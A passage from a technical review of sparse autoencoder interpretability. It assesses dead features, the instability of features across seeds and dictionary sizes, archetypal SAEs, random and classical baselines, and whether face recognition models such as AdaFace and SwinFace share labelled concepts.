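Two photographs can't show how often this happens, and the team reports no edits along random directions for comparison. The edits may also be unnaturally large. In a related experiment, they raised the "germany" activation from 0.3 to 20 and then 30 to make a search return a German police car. Among 50,000 ordinary photographs, activations above 15 occurred only 21 times.

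#### Dead features and choosing by eye

In two experiments that the same researcher ran on CLIP image embeddings in 2024, many features in a large dictionary were dead, meaning they never became active. The first experiment trained 163,840 features on 1.4 million images, with no method for reviving dead features, and 105,000 (about 65%) were dead. The second trained half as many features on 5 million images, and 26% were dead. The two runs differed in too many ways to tell which change helped most.

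In the first experiment, a language model labeled each feature after seeing its top images and a picture generated with the feature turned up very high. A human reviewer rated 63% of 200 randomly chosen labels as good or great. That is far more encouraging than Rot's "relatively few", but agreeing with a label is easier than coming up with it independently.

For the second experiment, the researcher chose between training runs by looking at generated pictures for a sample of features from each, since no available measure seemed good enough. This is a sensible way to catch bad runs, but it favours runs whose features look striking. Mixing the features from all runs and hiding which run each came from would make the choice fairer. The final estimate of how many features are readable should then use a new sample, because the chosen run may have won partly because its first sample happened to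 contain more readable features than usual.

### Why faces are harder to label than text

| Input | Embedding size | Dictionary size | Active features | Evidence for labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FaceMINT) | 512 | 65,536 | 200 to 941 | Two examiners agreed, as did 17 to 99% of survey respondents |
| Faces (SCOUT) | 512 | 8,192 | 32 | CLIP matched at least 80% of top images to the phrase |
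| Research abstracts | 1,536 | 3,072 to 9,216 | 16 to 64 | Language model predicted activity, median correlation 0.65 to 0.98 |
| Search passages | 768 | 24,576 | 32 | People found the right passage among ten 94% of the time |
| Medical texts | 1,024 | 3,072 | 64 | Language model predicted activity, correlation 0.44, or 0.23 to 0.33 on new collections |
| Phone calls | 192 | 200 | 20 | One feature found 95.5% of Spanish recordings |
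| Photographs (CLIP) | 768 | 6,144 | About 1,050 | 140 features matched a single word |

Text is easier to label partly because the label is often already in the input. If five abstracts all mention neutron stars, a word count can find the label. A photograph of someone squinting doesn't contain the word "squinting", so a person or an image model has to recognize the squint first.

Chance agreement is also much rarer in text than in faces. Suppose a collection covers 3,000 topics, each found in 0.5% of abstracts. The chance that five random abstracts all share a topic is about one in 100 million. Now suppose faces vary in 20 independent ways, each dividing people into two equal groups, such as men and women or light and dark hair. Five random faces will all match on at least one of these attributes 72% of the time. Complete agreement is very unlikely among 16 random faces, but Rot and colleagues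 required only that most images share a pattern. For any one attribute, the chance that more than half the faces fall into the same group is about 80% with 16 random faces and about 95% in a grid of 256.

Alignment makes this worse because it leaves a grid of very similar pictures. The remaining differences also tend to occur together, as age, baldness and grey hair do, so one grid can fit several labels. The same problem may also occur in text. In O'Neill's results, labels scored lower for machine learning abstracts than for astronomy abstracts, possibly because machine learning abstracts share more of their vocabulary, while astronomy abstracts range from planets to the early universe. The larger size of the astronomy collection may also have contributed to the difference.

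A text embedding model groups passages by meaning, which is what a label describes, whereas face and speaker recognition models only have to tell people apart. Many of the features most useful for this may be subtle combinations of shape or sound that have no everyday name. So for attributes that vary by degree, such as forehead height or head angle, comparing activations with a measurement is a better first step than asking people what 16 faces have in common.

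## Telling the model's structure from the autoencoder's

Suppose a feature's top images all show baseball caps, people agree on the label, and removing the cap from a photograph switches the feature off. The feature may still depend as much on the autoencoder's random initialization, dictionary size or training photographs as on the recognition model. To find out, a researcher can retrain the autoencoder, changing only one of those three, and check whether the feature reappears.

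| What changes | What a feature that survives is unlikely to be |
|---|---|
| Random seed | An accident of one training run |
| Dictionary size | A product of one setting |
| Method of finding directions | Something only an SAE would produce |
| Photographs | A quirk of one collection |
| Recognition model, replaced by an untrained copy | Something the model learned in training |

### Another random seed

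An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with the same text in the same order, changing only the seed, and counted the features that appeared in both of two runs.

Features come out of training in no particular order, so the two sets have to be paired up first. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. Here is a hypothetical case with two features per run:

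| | Run 2: eyewear | Run 2: hat |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1: eyeglasses | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Run 1: sunglasses | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The eyeglasses and sunglasses features from run 1 are both closest to the eyewear feature from run 2, but only one can be matched with it. Pairing eyeglasses with eyewear and sunglasses with hat gives a total cosine of 1.1, and the opposite pairing gives 0.9, so the first pairing is used. The sunglasses feature is therefore matched with hat at a cosine of 0.2, which means it has no real counterpart in run 2.

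Paulo and Belrose did this once with the encoder rows and once with the dictionary vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Two autoencoders with 32,768 features each for Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,072 features each for the much larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

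A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 45 degrees, so even shared features can differ noticeably. But it is far above chance, since the best match for a vector among 8,192 random directions in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.17.

The overlap shrank with larger dictionaries and more active features, and grew with longer training. Autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK ones. Judging by their size and number of active features, SCOUT's dictionaries should be more stable than FaceMINT's TopK dictionaries, but this is a guess based on results from language models.

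Features found in more runs had better explanations on average, but some found in only one run also scored well. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, yet the feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it. A single run therefore misses readable features. If a search for a facial attribute fails, it makes sense to train again with a new seed before concluding that the templates lack that attribute.

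Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more reassuring account of unstable features. They estimate the probability that each feature has a similar counterpart in an independent run. Stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones contribute little and mostly respond to rare surface forms of the text. The unstable features also lie in subspaces that recur across runs, although their individual directions change.

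For example, take the four coordinate axes in four dimensions as one set of vectors and (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½) as another. Both sets span the same space, but no vector in one has a cosine above 0.5 with any vector in the other. Comparing features across seeds would therefore turn up no matches. For faces, an unmatched feature may likewise contain real information from the model that the SAE has divided up arbitrarily, in which case the feature's label depends on the training run.

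Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the distinct features from several runs and obtained more stable autoencoders that explained as much variance as before.

### Tying the dictionary to the data

The problem is not confined to text. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained autoencoders four times on embeddings from each of several image models, changing only the seed. Their stability score is the average cosine after the best one-to-one pairing. For DINOv2 and dictionaries of 2,000 features, they report:

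| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| L1 SAE | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.54 |
| Convex NMF, an older method | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

As a first approximation, they interpret a stability of about 0.5 to mean that half the concepts survive and half are new. The average alone can't show this, because it would be the same if every feature had a partner at 0.54. But Paulo and Belrose found two distinct clusters in a language model, one of good matches and one of bad, which makes this interpretation plausible.

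The archetypal SAE is their remedy. An ordinary SAE can place a dictionary vector anywhere, including far from any real embedding. The archetypal version has to build each one as a weighted average of data points, with weights that are never negative and add up to one. Using every data point would be too expensive, so the researchers first group the data into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres. The relaxed version adds a small correction:

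D = WC + Λ

Each row of C is a cluster centre, each row of W is a set of weights, and Λ is the correction, whose size has a fixed limit.

Some of the stability comes from the design. In the published pseudocode, every dictionary vector starts as one of the cluster centres, so runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary regardless of the seed. Stability is also easy to achieve on its own, because a method that always returned the same arbitrary list would score 1.

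A test on synthetic collages is better evidence. Each picture combined four objects from a set of 9 to 20, and the SAE had one feature per object. The test measured how accurately the best feature for each object predicted whether that object was in the picture. The relaxed archetypal SAE was right 94 to 96% of the time, depending on the image model, and TopK was right 81 to 83% of the time. With 20 objects, always answering "absent" would already score 80%, so the gap between the two methods is more impressive than it looks.

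The remedy may work less well for faces. With 32,000 centres for the 360,000 people in Glint360K, each centre would represent a group of about 11 lookalikes, so a dictionary built from the centres might represent types of people more than attributes such as glasses.

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Changing the size of the autoencoder's dictionary can change what a feature responds to, even when the photographs and the recognition model stay the same. Two hypothetical face examples show how.

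- **Splitting.** A dictionary of 1,024 features has one for beards. A dictionary of 8,192 has separate features for full beards, goatees and stubble, and none for beards in general.
- **Absorption.** The larger dictionary has a feature for headwear that is active on hats, hoods and headscarves but not on baseball caps, because a cap feature has taken them over.

Sparsity encourages absorption. Suppose the template of someone wearing a cap contains a headwear direction h and a cap direction c, at right angles and each with strength 1. Rebuilding the template from h and c takes two active features, but a single feature pointing along h + c, with an activation of √2, rebuilds it just as well. Once the SAE has learned that feature, it no longer needs the headwear feature to rebuild templates of people wearing caps.

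To detect this, a researcher would have to run photographs of caps through both dictionaries and check whether the headwear feature activates in the small one but not in the large one.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a dictionary of any size gives the basic units of a model, meaning a set of features that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They tested completeness by adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. A fall in reconstruction error means the added feature supplies information the smaller dictionary lacked, while a rise means it overlaps with existing features, so the same information is counted twice.

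Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in an autoencoder half the size. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller autoencoder had cosines of only about 0.3. Adding features with a best cosine below 0.7 to the smaller autoencoder tended to reduce its error, so the smaller one was incomplete. A different seed could also produce unmatched features, but Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which more than 90% of features recurred across seeds in GPT-2 autoencoders of this L1 type. Most of the new features therefore probably come from the larger size.

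To test whether features break down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary vectors of the first. It described 49,152 vectors using 2,304 components, about four per vector. The vector for "Einstein" broke down into components for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's components, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time. But the components explained only 55% of the variance in the vectors, so they may miss part of what a feature like "Einstein" represents.

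They conclude that no single autoencoder size gives a complete set of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the size that suits the task. They studied only two language models.

The same analysis would suit FaceMINT's "Bald white men" feature. If its dictionary vector were an equal mixture of perpendicular directions for "bald", "white" and "man", its cosine with each would be 1/√3, or about 0.58. Under a matching rule with a cutoff of 0.7, it would therefore count as a new feature, even if a smaller dictionary already contained all three directions. Checking whether a few vectors from the smaller dictionary add up to this one would avoid the mistake.

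### Random and simpler baselines

An SAE should also beat a version of itself that has learned much less. Korznikov and colleagues built three such versions for language models. One keeps its dictionary vectors at their random starting values. Another lets them move, but only as far as a cosine of 0.8 with where they started. The third freezes the encoder instead, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the dictionary. For BatchTopK autoencoders with 160 active features on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the averages over three seeds were:

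| Version | Variance explained | Predicting a concept from one feature | Editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary nearly frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Dictionary frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 in the second column of results. A separate test measured how well a written description predicts a feature's activity. The fully trained version scored 0.90 and the nearly frozen one scored 0.88.

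These results show that a high score doesn't prove an SAE has found the model's own features, but they are weaker evidence against the features themselves. A "nearly frozen" vector can still learn a lot, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point. Both versions with restricted dictionaries also have fully trained encoders, and the encoder determines which inputs activate a feature. It can learn to detect baseball caps even if the feature's dictionary vector points in a random direction.

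The frozen encoder is the fairer test of labels based on top images, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Full training also gave significantly better results in 21 of 30 comparisons on predicting concepts and 20 of 30 on editing, so the word "match" in the paper's abstract is too strong.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained autoencoders with random ones on CLIP, using features active on fewer than 0.1% of images, the same upper limit as in FaceMINT. Some trained features were clearly more coherent, but many were ambiguous and the difference wasn't always sharp.

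#### Clusters and untrained networks

Simpler methods sometimes do better than an SAE. Klindt and colleagues grouped the activations of an image classifier with k-means, which assigns each input to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres, and used the centres as directions. They scored each direction by how similar its top five images were, with higher scores being better. K-means averaged −0.0159 and the best SAE −0.0188. The units are arbitrary, so the size of the gap is hard to judge. The test also used an early layer of a network trained on very small images, and k-means has an advantage on any similarity score because it groups similar inputs.

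More relevant here, they found that cluster directions were more interpretable than single neurons even in untrained networks. Some of the order a researcher sees in a grid must therefore come from the pictures and the architecture. Running the whole FaceMINT procedure on an untrained copy of AdaFace would show which labels need a trained recognition model. The label "Caricatures, comics" might well still appear, since drawings differ from photographs in colour and texture.

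#### A classical method

*DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs with an updated version of K-SVD, a classical algorithm that alternates between two steps. It first holds the dictionary fixed and picks each embedding's active features one at a time, choosing the feature that best fits the part of the embedding not yet accounted for. It then adjusts each dictionary vector to fit the embeddings that use it. The two methods performed similarly on six measures for language models, with similar results on DINOv2 image embeddings, although an SAE could plausibly do worse because its encoder has to choose all the features in a single pass. Valentin and colleagues conclude that SAEs do find strong solutions.

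That addresses the concern that SAEs are poor optimisers, but it doesn't show that the two methods found the same features. The frozen baselines are also a reason to distrust agreement on scores alone.

Valentin and colleagues also discuss when the right set of active features can be recovered at all. If μ is the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between any two dictionary vectors, standard algorithms are guaranteed to succeed when the number of active features k satisfies

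k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

For 8,192 vectors in 512 dimensions, μ can't be lower than about 0.043, so even a perfectly spread dictionary guarantees recovery of at most 12 active features. SCOUT uses 32 on average and FaceMINT at least 200. Recovery may still succeed with more than 12, but nothing guarantees that a face's active features are the only reasonable way to describe it.

Enkhbayar's knockoff test guards against a different error, chance matches between features and a label. A face study could use it when searching thousands of features for ones that track baldness, but a feature that passes might still be missing from an autoencoder trained with a different seed.

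### What defenders of SAEs reply

Many critics of sparse autoencoders also defend them. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the space, without assuming that it lists everything the model uses.

Peng and colleagues go further in their position paper, arguing that SAEs are good for discovering unknown concepts but much less so for acting on known ones. Researchers who already know the concept can collect examples and train a classifier. A dictionary is useful when they don't know what to look for, because it supplies candidates. Instability matters less for discovery, since a feature that appears in one run out of ten can still suggest a hypothesis worth testing on new photographs.

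This is a good defence of browsing a dictionary, as Rot's team did. It applies less to SCOUT, because a SCOUT search starts with a known concept. It also doesn't cover claims about the model itself. If someone reports that a recognition model represents "bald white men" as a unit, the feature needs to reappear in autoencoders trained with other seeds and dictionary sizes.

### Concepts shared by two face models

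Rot and colleagues give some evidence that their features reflect more than a single model. They write that AdaFace and SwinFace share many concepts, although the models differ in architecture, loss function and training set. They suggest that networks trained for similar tasks learn similar features.

The published examples include no label shared by AdaFace and SwinFace. The eight labels for AdaFace are infants, caricatures, overweight people, older men with beards, baseball caps, young Asian men, bindis and bald white men. The eight for SwinFace are squinting, eyeglasses, dark hair, Arab headdress, nasolabial folds, large foreheads, obstructed mouths and red cheeks. The team may have seen shared concepts among the features it didn't publish, but it gives no count and leaves a systematic comparison of the two models to future work.

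Even a long list of shared labels would be evidence against only one idea, that each feature is an accident of one network or training run. It would support little more than that, because both autoencoders were trained on Glint360K and the same two examiners named the features. If many people in a collection wear baseball caps, almost any embedding that places similar pictures close together could produce a cap feature. The same limitation applies to SCOUT's four recognition models, because their autoencoders were also trained on Glint360K.

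A stronger test would divide the people in Glint360K into two halves, train AdaFace's autoencoder on one half and SwinFace's on the other, and compare the features on photographs that neither autoencoder had used. Each model has its own coordinate system, so the test would compare the features' activations rather than directly comparing their dictionary vectors. Suppose each model has a cap feature that is active on 1,000 of a million new photographs, each of a different person. Two unrelated features would share about one photograph by chance, so an overlap of several hundred would be strong evidence that they respond to the same thing. The test should also repeat the procedure on an untrained network to show how much overlap comes from the photographs alone.

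Rot and colleagues report no second seed, no second dictionary size and no random or untrained baseline for their labels. They use PCA only to compare densities. The FaceMINT library includes pretrained autoencoders, so one useful check would require no training. The four autoencoder types for AdaFace all work on the same templates, so their dictionary vectors can be compared by cosine similarity. Most of the named AdaFace features come from the JumpReLU autoencoder. Searching for their counterparts in the other three would show whether "Infants" or "Bindi" depends on that one dictionary.
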